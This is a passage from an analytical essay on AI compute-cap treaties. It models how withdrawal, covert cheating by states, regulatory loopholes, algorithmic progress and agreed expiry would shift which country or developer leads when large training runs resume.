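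The remaining parties can use the same months. Suppose that a compliant state needs two months to restart its programme, counting from the announcement. Four months' notice covers that with time to spare, and the withdrawing state gains nothing at the start from having prepared earlier. If the compliant state needs six months, perhaps because it let its research teams break up, the withdrawing state races alone for two. If r is the restart time in months, including the time spent deciding, and N is the notice period, the head start under a bilateral treaty is

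head start = r − N, or zero if N is longer than r.

Rival governments may take longer to decide how to respond than to do the technical work, because they know that withdrawals are sometimes reversed. The United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, but the agreement's rules delayed its exit until November 2020, and a new president rejoined within months. A similar delay might save a compute cap agreement, but it would also give cautious governments a reason to wait. If they waited past the end of the notice period, the withdrawing state would start alone.

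One plausible view is that notice preserves the existing order, because everyone gets the same start date and what happens next depends on working chips. Even the fastest large data centres took about as long to build as Finke's whole notice period, so each country would restart with roughly the chips it had when the withdrawal was announced. That would favour the United States.

On the other view, the shared date matters less because the withdrawing state chose it. That state could wait until a new data centre opened or an election distracted its rival. By the time it gave notice, it might already have its staff, power supply and code in place. It might even have built up a chip industry while still a member, which is the case that worries Scher and colleagues.

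The first view is stronger where rivals can match the preparation within the notice period. They can probably reassemble a team and update old code in a few months, if they have kept the people. They can't match a new chip industry in that time, but inspectors who count chips would see it growing for years, so rivals would have warning well before the announcement. A better training method is harder to deal with, because only a few people might know about it and counting chips would not reveal it.

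### The running example: withdrawal at month 12

Suppose the follower in Gan's example withdraws and its exit takes effect at month 12, when both countries can do their own research twice as fast as when the pause began.

If both countries restart on that day, the leader extends its lead. With Gan's fitted values, it initially advances about 2.7 times as fast as the follower, up from 1.6 times when the pause began. The ratio has grown because extra chips speed up research but not copying, which the follower mostly relies on. Six months after the restart, the capability gap has roughly tripled.

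A follower that had as many chips as the leader and didn't need to copy it would do much better. It would start about 2.4 months behind and keep up from there.

The picture also changes if the leader hesitates. In the main example, the follower then closes in on a stationary target:

| Leader's delay after the withdrawal takes effect | Share of the original gap that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
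| 2 months | 71% |
| 4 months | 47% |
| 6 months | 25% |
| 8 months | 6% |
| 8.6 months | None: the follower draws level |

Under a bilateral treaty with four months' notice, the leader could take up to 12.6 months from the announcement and still restart in first place. With a year's notice, it would have 20.6 months. These figures assume the follower respects the cap until its notice runs out.

Longer notice would not help in the same way under a multilateral treaty if the leader delayed its own notice. A leader that gave notice nine months after the follower would also restart nine months after it, whether the treaty required four months' notice or 12, and would by then have fallen to second place.

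Preparation alone is unlikely to put a state that is clearly behind into the lead. A two-month delay shrinks the leader's lead by less than a third, and the leader would need to delay for most of a year to lose first place. Between close rivals, the best-prepared state could well start ahead. The follower with equal chips would pass a leader that delayed for only two and a half months, roughly as long as a government might spend on consultations.

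Preparation could change the ranking of companies more easily than the ranking of countries. Before announcing its withdrawal, a government could choose one developer and give it extra chips and staff, while that company's domestic competitors would learn of the plan only from the announcement. Companies in the remaining countries would all hear the news at about the same time.

### Withdrawal by the leader

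When the leader withdraws, it is already in first place, so only the size of its lead is uncertain. The follower in the main example would lose ground even if it restarted on the same day, and more if it hesitated. Copying the leader would reduce the follower's losses as the gap widened, but a leader that had just returned to racing would have good reason to stop publishing and tighten its security. If the leader prevented all copying, the follower would have to rely on its own research, which runs at about 13% of the leader's pace at the same level of capability.

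If the leading state announces its withdrawal from the cap in advance, the notice period helps a follower most if it uses the time to obtain chips or learn the leader's methods. Using the time to reassemble a research team would help less, because the follower would still be much slower than the leader once the race resumed.

### Withdrawal by the follower

Open withdrawal is a poor strategy for a follower that expects the leader to respond immediately, because it also frees the leader from the cap. In the main example, the gap between them, which is fixed under the cap, would start to grow. The follower would do better to stay in the agreement or, if it thought it could avoid detection, to cheat.

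A follower that gives notice anyway may expect the leader to hesitate, or it may have caught up in chips or found a training method that its rivals don't have. It could also be acting for domestic political reasons that have little to do with AI. The leader cannot easily tell which explanation is right, but it should probably assume that the follower is better prepared than it appears from its public models. If the leader waits for more evidence, it could lose the chance to restart while it is still ahead.

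### Pressure from a non-signatory

A non-signatory does not have to announce its plans, so the signatories have no warning until they notice its chip purchases or construction work. If it needs four months to build a data centre, and the signatories spot the construction at once and give 12 months' notice that day, it can train without limits for eight months before they are free to respond. With Finke's four-month notice period, they would be free to respond when the data centre opened.

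Finke may overstate the outsider's position by assuming that it would then be level with the leading signatories. An outsider that could only just manage a training run at the limit would still be behind the larger models that signatories had kept from before the cap, unless better algorithms had made up the difference. The signatories would also have far more chips to restart with.

The signatories' response could still change the order among them. If one withdrew to keep ahead of the outsider, it could also pass the other signatories, who would have to withdraw too or fall behind. Raising the limit together would avoid this. Finke suggests that an outsider's sudden progress could also count as a fundamental change under Article 62. That argument looks weak for any treaty that follows these proposals, because Article 62 applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and the proposals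 discuss this one at length.

MIRI's answer is to keep the outsider from getting chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of its text, reserves AI chips and chip-making capacity that could lead to superintelligence for the parties, who accept supervision in return. In the later draft, Scher and colleagues would deny non-parties AI chips and the machines that make them. They suggest that the parties could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. Restricting the supply of chips is plausible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that those chips require.

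Such a ban would probably prevent an outsider from building a data centre on the scale Finke has in mind. It would be less likely to stop a purchase of 1,000 chips, since many restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. A lower training limit takes fewer chips to reach, so a stricter cap depends more on stopping small shipments.

### Withdrawal that conceals earlier cheating

A state that has already trained a forbidden model can give notice, wait until its withdrawal takes effect, and release the model as if it were new. Once it has given notice, hiring and construction that would earlier have made inspectors suspicious have an innocent explanation. As Helfer (2010) notes in *Exiting Custom*, a state remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect, but it would still have the model.

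A long notice period can make this kind of cheating more rewarding. Suppose that Gan's follower gives a year's notice on the first day of the pause and secretly returns to full speed that day. It catches up with the leader after 12 months, just as its withdrawal takes effect. If it instead gives a year's notice at month 12 and secretly speeds up then, it catches up in 8.6 months, more than three months before the leader expects it to speed up. With four months' notice at month 12, it would close only about 53% of the gap before both countries were free to race.

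A year's notice protects compliant states only if inspectors keep working until the year ends, as they would under MIRI's draft. A withdrawing state might expel them early, but it would be breaking the treaty while still a party to it. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, the other party to a bilateral treaty may end or suspend it after a material breach. That party would normally have to allow three months for objections, but could act sooner in a case of special urgency.

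Governments may also disagree about whether a state has left. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, and withdrew again in 2003. Many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty, but North Korea has still built nuclear weapons.

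A similar dispute over a compute cap could delay the states that had kept the rules. If they insisted the treaty was still in force, they would remain bound by its limits while the departing state trained larger models. To restart lawfully, they would have to argue the departing state was in breach, which could take longer than accepting its withdrawal and leaving on the same date.

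## Gradual erosion through loopholes: do the least strict states start ahead?

A compute cap can erode gradually without cheating or a withdrawal. Besides better algorithms and exemptions, the causes can include activities that the treaty's definitions leave out and governments that supervise their companies less closely than others do.

The largest of these loopholes is probably better software, meaning better algorithms and training data. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A cap would end that growth but not improvements in software, so Finke expects AI to keep advancing even under a limit below what developers commonly use.

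### What better software does to a fixed limit

MIRI's draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. That figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the first stage of training.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median line implies that the compute needed falls 16-fold each year, and a weighted average implies 60-fold. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, now prefers an estimate of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress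 in AI* (2025) compared old and new model designs in experiments, and Ho calculates that its results imply a lower figure of about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP.

How long a cap at MIRI's limits would last depends heavily on which of these rates is used. The table assumes that the ban on research fails and progress continues at the same rate.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Starting-date compute that a 10²⁴ FLOP run would match after two years | Time until a 10²² FLOP run, which needs no approval, matches a 10²⁴ FLOP run at the start |
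|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 years |
| 16-fold | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.1 years |

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, took very roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A run at MIRI's ceiling would match that in under two years at tenfold a year, or in almost four years at threefold.

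The parties could respond by lowering the limit, as *The Closing Window* (2026) argues they would have to. But Scher and colleagues point out that the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate. If it shrank threefold a year, it would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years. If it shrank tenfold a year, it would fall below two within a year. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, so inspectors would soon be unable to enforce the lower limit.

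Recent history gives a rough test. One published proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. If governments had adopted that limit at the start of 2023, it would have ruled out GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 126 on Epoch AI's capability index. It would have allowed Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. That model scores 148 and took just over a quarter of GPT-4's compute.

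This comparison probably overstates how fast a real cap would erode, because Moonshot could learn from much larger models that a cap would have prevented. Training a small model on a large one's output helps it reach a level that another model has already reached but, as Ho notes, does not help it go further. Erosion might therefore be fast until permitted runs matched the best models from before the cap, and slower after that.

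Progress could also slow because some algorithms give large gains only in very large runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most past gains to a few changes of this kind. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, it suggests that a decade of progress may have raised efficiency only 20-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in Ho's earlier work. If so, much of what looks like software progress came from the growth in compute that a cap would stop. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's ceiling. Ho also observes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

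*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) comes closest to measuring the progress developers could still make under a compute cap, because it tracks how much capability they got from a fixed compute budget over time. The median gain was about 0.4 units a year on the paper's own scale, but individual estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6. That range is too wide for negotiators to reliably predict how long a given limit would stay effective.

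### What the rules leave out

A cap on training does not limit inference, the running of finished models. MIRI's draft counts any process that adjusts a model's parameters as training, so letting a finished model work longer on a problem falls outside it. Existing laws have the same gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the training-compute thresholds it reviewed, including the EU AI Act's, imposes any duty on inference. Scher and colleagues deliberately left inference out because controls on it would be more invasive, and because they judged in August 2025 that running existing models would not do much to bring superintelligence closer. That judgement becomes less likely to hold as models get better at research.

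Inference is also getting more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated how quickly the computation open-weight models need for a given problem is falling, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes the result as about a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a country with a fixed stock of chips could get about three times as much work from its AI systems each year as the year before, and could use some of it to research better training methods.

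Post-training needs its own limit because it takes so little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, typically takes less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, so a ceiling meant for full-sized training runs would hardly affect it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set numerical thresholds, with bans starting at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, but only MIRI's gives a figure for post-training. The omission could matter a great deal, because post-training can greatly improve a model's efficiency. Ho's review credits the first reasoning models, which were post-trained to work through problems at length, with a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests, equal to a year of progress at Ho's preferred rate.

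Exemptions can also loosen a cap. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body exempt activities that appear safe, unless the United States or China objects. Some exemptions would permit supervised runs above the ceiling, and others would make approval the default for runs below it. Each might be sensible by itself, but a company that trains a very large medical model keeps its engineers in practice at running large clusters, and its rivals would have to relearn that skill when the cap ended.

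National enforcement can differ most where there are no foreign inspectors. Under MIRI's draft, a lenient government could not approve a run above 10²² FLOP on its own, but each government would police smaller runs itself and enforce the research ban through its own agency, with its own penalties. The draft also allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites such as military data centres, and Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might consider this unfair. A cap that relied on national licensing throughout would leave much more to each regulator. Some regulators might be lenient even if their governments did not intend it, for example because local officials wanted to protect a successful company.

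### A long warning that triggers no response

Governments might have years to react to steady erosion, far longer than they would have after most cheating or a short notice period. They would still have to agree on what the warning signs meant.

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei's estimate and the benchmarks measure different things, and developers can tune a model to score well on tests without making it as good at everything else. A government that saw such a jump under a cap would have to work out whether its rival had found a better method, copied one, or stopped enforcing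 the rules, and it might not have grounds for complaint in every case.

Gradual erosion might never lead to an accepted finding of a violation, because each step is lawful, or at least arguably so. In Finke's scenario, states comply mainly to protect their reputations, and making full use of an exemption does a state's reputation little harm. A stricter government's easiest response is to allow its own developers whatever the laxer state allows. It then doesn't have to make an accusation it can't prove, and its companies will probably be asking for the same freedom. Nobody has seen this happen under a compute cap, so the prediction is based only on incentives.

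Tightening the rules would be harder than relaxing enforcement. MIRI's draft lets the technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. The United States or China could therefore keep open a loophole that benefited its own developers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the EU AI Act as a more flexible model because the European Commission can update its threshold without full parliamentary approval, but rival powers have no such shared executive.

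### How slowly a leader can go

Gan's overtaking result helps to show when lax enforcement would change the order. It concerns a leader that slows down without stopping, while the follower works at full speed. Let ν (nu) be the leader's speed, in capability gained per month. As before, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. The gap G changes each month by

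ν − a − δG.

The leader's progress widens the gap, while the follower's research and copying narrow it. These effects balance when the gap reaches

G* = (ν − a)/δ.

From a starting gap of G₀, the gap moves towards that level over time:

G(t) = G* + (G₀ − G*) × e^(−δt).

If ν is below *a*, G* is negative, so the gap passes through zero and the follower takes the lead, provided both programmes continue for long enough. Otherwise G* is zero or positive, and the follower never overtakes. Copying affects how soon the follower overtakes but not whether it does, because a follower that has drawn level has nothing left to copy.

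Setting G(t) to zero gives an overtaking date of (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/(a − ν)). This is the earlier catch-up formula with a − ν in place of *a*. With the same fitted values as before, the results are:

| Leader's speed, relative to the follower's own research | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| Stopped | The follower overtakes after 12 months |
| Half as fast | The follower overtakes after 16 months |
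| 90% as fast | The follower overtakes after 28 months |
| Equal | The gap shrinks towards zero but never closes |
| Twice as fast | The gap settles at 26% of its original size |
| 4.9 times as fast (full speed) | The gap stays the same |

In Gan's full model, where chips accumulate and better AI speeds up research, the leader can keep first place by using as little as 0.86% of its compute to make AI more capable, compared with the 50% it uses at full speed. The minimum is low because the follower does little research of its own. If the leader uses 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

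Gan described a government that restrains its own companies while a foreign rival races. Applying the result to uneven compliance, with a strict leader and a lax follower, is an inference. The two cases differ somewhat because a lax state under a cap would still face some limits. These would make its research slower than the rival's in Gan's example, so the leader could go more slowly too.

On this reading, a lax follower that relies on copying could take the lead only if the leader's rules almost stopped the leader's progress. A follower with equally good chips and researchers could take the lead even if the rules slowed the leader much less. If such a follower started six months behind, copied nothing, and worked at a constant speed, it would pass a leader working at half the follower's speed after 12 months, and one working at 80% of the follower's speed after 30 months.

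### Three candidates for the lead

If research stays legal and the cap still prevents large runs, the developers with the best algorithms and data should lead, because no one can pull ahead with larger training runs. That probably favours today's leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models and reasoning models. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and they could still run many small ones under a cap. The leading American companies can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

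A lead in small training runs might not last once large runs resumed. Developers need to test a method at many sizes to learn how well it scales, and the cap would forbid the largest tests. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look promising in small runs but disappoint in large ones. After the cap ended, the company with the best methods at 10²⁴ FLOP could discover that a competitor's methods worked better at 10²⁶.

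If enforcement is uneven, developers under the laxest regulator would gain most from a cap that also bans research, as MIRI's does. A leader that fully obeyed such a ban would make almost no progress, so ν would be close to zero, and even a slow research programme in a lax country could eventually overtake it. If the cap permitted research, a leader that obeyed it would still make progress and would be much harder to overtake.

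Non-signatories and developers of open models would benefit most from copying, but copying alone would not put them ahead. Epoch AI thinks that training on a stronger model's output can cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. New methods also spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But leading companies can copy open models too, and a developer that understands a rival's method might still need three months for a new training run.

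For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that such developers could make up for having a tenth of the frontier companies' compute. A cap would reduce this disadvantage, because the leading signatories could no longer put their extra chips into one enormous training run. This is how the non-signatory in Finke's scenario could catch up with them.

A developer that already had strong algorithms and a lenient regulator would be best placed. Leniency would help a country much less if it still copied most of its methods. If that country got ahead, it would have to rely on its own slower research, and the former leader could start copying from it. Gan's model leaves out this reverse copying, so it may overstate how long a lenient state could hold the lead.

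### Whether everyone would drift together

One could object that erosion should hardly affect developers' ranking, because better algorithms reach everyone and governments match each other's concessions. Gan's formula partly supports this. If both countries' research slows by the same proportion, ν stays above *a* and the leader keeps its place.

Its lead could still shrink to almost nothing. If a weakened cap holds both countries' own research to a tenth of full speed, while copying still closes 13% of the gap each month, the formula gives a final gap a tenth as large as the original. After one year, 28% of the lead would be left. Secrecy would slow this convergence by making copying harder, while publishing nearly all research, as Plan A proposes, could speed it up.

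Governments are also unlikely to loosen their rules at the same time. If the stricter government takes months to match each concession, developers in the laxer country work faster during every delay, and their gains add up. Between close rivals, this could put the trailing developer ahead before either government could say when the cap had stopped working.

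## Agreed expiry: do the earlier leaders keep their place?

Developers who led when a compute cap began may lose much of their lead by the time the parties agree to end it. The cap may last five or ten years, during which followers can catch up without breaking any rule. Apart from this delay, an agreed end seems to favour the earlier leaders, because nobody has cheated or withdrawn and every developer can learn the restart date at the same time.

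### Dates, steps and safety findings

Finke distinguishes two kinds of condition that a treaty can attach to its limit on training compute. When the parties meet a relaxation condition, the limit rises. A termination condition is a relaxation condition that ends the agreement for good. The difference is partly one of degree, because a limit that rises far enough no longer restrains anyone.

A cap could therefore end by agreement in at least three ways:

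- The treaty has a fixed end date, and the cap lapses then unless the parties extend it.
- The parties raise the limit in steps until it stops mattering.
- The parties lift the cap once they accept certain findings about safety, whenever that happens.

Finke grades possible conditions on how accurately they track the real danger, how easily everyone can verify that the parties have met them, how much sovereignty they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

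| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. As a condition for ending the cap, it scores best on accuracy, which Finke considers the most important quality, but governments would have to agree on how to measure preparedness. They could appoint a council of experts, or require a capable model to withstand a fixed period of attack by well-paid testers. A date is much easier to check, but the cap would then end whether or not AI had become safer to build.

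Finke recommends combining the two. The cap would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the safety conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. The model is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, in which governments committed to research and left the binding limits to a protocol two years later. An AI agreement would instead set the limits first and the conditions for lifting them later.

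Plan A combines a rising ceiling with a safety condition. Its 2040 date is only a guess at when researchers will know how to make AI systems trustworthy. Astral Codex Ten favors waiting until 2100 if the AI systems doing the research said they needed that long. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published an interview about the plan with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it. By their account, the pause can continue indefinitely if the problem remains unsolved.

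Plan A also ends without a return to racing. Governments first give trusted AI systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence comes afterwards. Countries' ranking in AI would matter much less at that point than if a fixed term ran out and everyone went back to competing.

### Years of warning and a late decision

Under Finke's terms, governments would know the earliest scheduled end of the cap five years in advance. No other ending gives such clear warning. Erosion can take as long, but governments may disagree about whether it is happening. If the cap ends on a safety condition, there is no date set in advance, though the parties can follow the research and take part in the decision to end it.

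Agreed expiry also gives no state a reason to punish another, because nobody has broken a promise. Governments therefore don't have to spend months judging evidence or choosing sanctions. If the treaty allows it, a state that needs six months to restart its programme can begin the work six months before the cap expires.

An agreed end date gives developers less warning if the treaty can be renewed. START ran for 15 years with the option of five-year extensions, and New START for ten with one extension of up to five. The United States and Russia agreed to that extension only shortly before New START would have lapsed. If governments handled a compute cap in the same way, a developer could be weeks from the end date without knowing whether the cap would be extended. A state that wrongly expected an extension might restart months late. A compute cap treaty could reduce this risk by requiring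 governments to decide on renewal a year before the end date.

### When the gap survives the pause

The earlier leaders are most likely to stay ahead if the cap actually stops progress on both sides, as in Gan's example, where the capability gap is the same on the restart date as when the cap began. After a 36-month pause, the follower would have to work for about three and a half months while the leader remained paused to catch up, so the leader would have to restart very late to lose first place.

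A fixed date also limits what a follower can gain by cheating late. The leader will restart on that date even if it has noticed nothing, so a cheating follower has to draw level before then if it wants to start ahead. Near the end of the pause it no longer has time. Gan puts the turning point of a 36-month pause at month 31.8, when the 4.2 months that remain are equal to the follower's catch-up time. Applying the same fitted values to other pauses gives these results:

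| Length of the pause | Latest month in which a follower can start cheating and still draw level | Final period in which the date protects the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Month 0 | 12 months |
| 24 months | About month 16.5 | 7.5 months |
| 36 months | Month 31.8 | 4.2 months |
| 60 months | About month 58.8 | 1.2 months |

The protected period is shorter in longer pauses because the follower has more chips by the end. Plan A's pause lasts about 60 months, from 2035 to 2040, but its protected period should be longer than the table implies because compute would grow more slowly than in Gan's example, where it quadruples every year. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes the planners' estimate for those years, which works out to compute growth of 26% to 100% a year.

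Late cheating could still be worthwhile for a follower that would settle for a close second place. With the same fitted values, a follower that broke the rules three months before the end of a 36-month pause would close about three-quarters of the gap. In the last month alone it would close more than a quarter. A leader that cheats is already in first place, so an end date only limits how far it can pull ahead of the follower.

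An agreed end date could also protect the leader once inspections become too expensive. Gan models two governments that pay for monitoring only while it costs less than they gain from the pause. As catch-up time falls, they need more monitoring to deter cheating, and after month 18.9 it costs too much. In a 36-month pause, this leaves about 13 months in which neither affordable monitoring nor the approaching restart protects the leader. A pause of just under 26 months would have no such gap, because by month 18.9 the follower would already have too little time left to catch up. Gan's costs and benefits are illustrative, so 26 months is not a recommendation for a real treaty, but negotiators could use the same reasoning to choose an end date.

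### Followers that catch up within the rules

All of this assumes that the follower learns nothing new during the pause and doesn't narrow the gap in chips. Neither assumption would hold under Plan A, whose slowly rising ceiling also helps followers.

The larger change is in research. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, recommends "total research transparency", under which frontier developers would publish almost all their algorithms, code and experiments at once. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and work with the same access as a leading company's staff. Developers would keep secret their models' parameters, much of their training data and a few other details.

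The supplement estimates that, counting algorithms alone, about 67% of progress would leak to covert projects under this rule, compared with 47% with filtering by auditors and 14% under the strictest secrecy. A foreign company working openly in the research data centres would presumably learn at least as much as a covert project. Much of what it missed would be large training datasets, which are harder to pass on than ideas.

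Public research would probably change the order of companies more than the order of countries. It would remove most of a company's advantage if that advantage came from better methods, but not if it came from having more chips. In early 2026, Anthropic had the top model in Stanford's comparison but much less compute than OpenAI, so a long period of open research might have favoured OpenAI.

Some published methods would also go unused during the deal. In Forethought's description of Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and the governments then ban the ones they judge too dangerous. If the parties lifted those bans along with the cap, every developer with enough chips could adopt the methods on the same day, and the companies that invented them would have little advantage.

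Chips would spread too. Forethought gives these shares of the world's compute in the Plan A scenario:

| | Before the deal | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% |

The United States would go from ten times China's compute to 1.75 times. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, US research would go from about 3.2 times as fast as China's to 1.3 times as fast, if both countries used their chips equally well.

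The 2040 shares matter most if the deal ends by agreement, because the two sides would have no reason to destroy each other's chips and would restart with those shares. If the deal broke down and they destroyed each other's new chips, each would fall back on the chips it had in cold storage, which keep the old proportions.

Forethought worries that this would leave China much better placed to win a race. The essay is mainly about a deal that breaks down, but after an agreed end China would have the same chips and methods, along with the industrial strength that Forethought thinks could make it dominant. The essay calls this objection "far from decisive", because Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

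For other reasons, Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite design, which would freeze the stock of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. That would probably preserve more of the American lead in compute, though followers could still copy methods.

On Plan A's figures, the United States would probably still start in the lead. It would have more chips than any other country, and the 45% of chips in the rest of the world would be split among many countries that might not act together. But its lead in methods would be mostly gone and its lead in chips much smaller, so a modest advantage in data or talent could put another country ahead.

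### One likely winner or dozens

Some readers of Plan A object that it would increase the number of competitors. Without a deal, one or two American companies might be the first to build superintelligence, but after ten years of open research and growing chip supplies, dozens of developers around the world might be able to build it. Forethought also lists the growing number of projects capable of racing as one of the plan's dangers.

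The planners agree that capability would spread, and they want it to. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said it would be terrible for a few chief executives, or one president, to control the most capable AI systems. The plan is meant to "let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier", and by 2036 or 2037 in the scenario AI is close to an ordinary commodity. In a reply to another critic, the AI Futures Project listed the spread of frontier AI to more companies and countries among the plan's advantages. The two sides therefore disagree much more about whether the early leaders should lose their advantage than about whether they would.

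It is harder to believe that the leaders would sign. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the AI evaluation group METR, supports the idea but says it would be very hard to achieve. Companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The essay expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* itself predicts opposition from leading AI companies and large parts of the US executive branch.

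If negotiators settled for auditors, the followers would learn fewer methods and more of the old gap would remain. The levelling argument is therefore strong for Plan A as written but weaker for the sort of cap the United States seems most likely to accept.

### Who can end the cap, and who can prolong it

The voting rule could affect who leads when the cap ends as much as the length of the pause does. Under a fixed term, the parties must agree to continue, so one major party can end the cap by refusing to extend it. This gives more bargaining power to the state that expects to gain most from a race. If the parties must instead agree to raise the limit, a refusal keeps the cap in place, and bargaining power shifts to the state that gains from delay. MIRI's draft follows the second rule, because either the United States or China could block an increase.

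Under Plan A's projected shares, delay helps China. China would have a reason to block increases until its chips and models had caught up, while the United States would have a reason to let a fixed term run out early. Neither government would necessarily vote that way. An American president who feared losing control of AI might extend the cap even if doing so gave up the country's lead.

Plan A has no voting rule. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project points to a dispute in the scenario over AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban. The critic doubts that either country would let others cast a deciding vote. The AI Futures Project replied that it had deliberately left the arrangement loose and would accept a better proposal.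 According to Astral Codex Ten, other countries would be little more than observers, so they could have 45% of the world's compute and hardly any say over the restart date.

Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could approve the next phase if unanimity seemed unlikely. Membership would be valuable because members could pick a date that suited their own developers. Requiring a global AI project before the cap ends carries a similar risk. If the treaty requires a particular state to take part, that state can keep the cap in force by staying out.

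### Restarting together or in turn

A single restart date preserves whatever gap exists between developers on that day, while a staggered restart can change the gap quickly. If each developer may resume large training runs only after passing its own safety review, established companies with large safety teams might pass first, but so might weaker companies with a lenient national reviewer.

In Gan's example, a follower that restarted one month before the leader at the end of a 36-month pause would close 29% of the gap. A two-month head start would close 58%, and a three-month head start 85%. If two national reviewers allowed restarts a few months apart, the follower could therefore erase most of the leader's advantage.

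Raising the limit in steps has a gentler effect than removing it all at once. Any rival that can afford a training run at the new limit stays close to the leaders, and developers with more chips regain their full advantage only when the last limit ends.

### Preparing for the end date

Finke warns that developers who expect the cap to end will use the remaining time to prepare for faster work. The parties might have to tighten the limits to compensate, which would make them harder to enforce.

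If preparation is legal, five years is long enough for most rivals to match each other's data centres and research teams. Developers' positions when the cap expires would then depend largely on their access to chips. Keeping American export controls in force during the cap would preserve the American lead, while a deal that let China buy or make more chips would reduce it.

If the treaty bans developers from preparing for the cap's expiry, which of them lead afterward depends more on how strictly each government enforces the ban, since inspectors would see little of the preparation apart from chip deliveries. Developers under a strict regulator could start behind equally capable rivals whose government ignored violations.

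If the cap's end depends on safety findings, preparing for it is more expensive because nobody knows how long to stay ready. A large company can keep its engineers and chips busy serving customers until then. A smaller rival with neither such a business nor a government willing to pay might have to let its team go. A fixed date would suit that rival better, since it could save its money and hire in the final year.

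## Whether a head start or a larger stock of chips decides the race

A developer that leads when large training runs resume can still lose the race. A rival with far more chips may overtake it within months, and the way the compute cap ended will have mattered only for those months. But if a short lead is enough to win the race, or to keep others from competing, the way the cap ends could decide who wins.

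### A follower that gets in front and still loses

In one of Gan's calculations, the follower secretly returns to full speed on the first day of a 36-month pause, while the leader stays halted until the pause ends. The follower passes the leader at month 12 and is still ahead at month 36. But the leader is the first to reach the end of the scale, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It gets there at month 39.6, less than four months after restarting.

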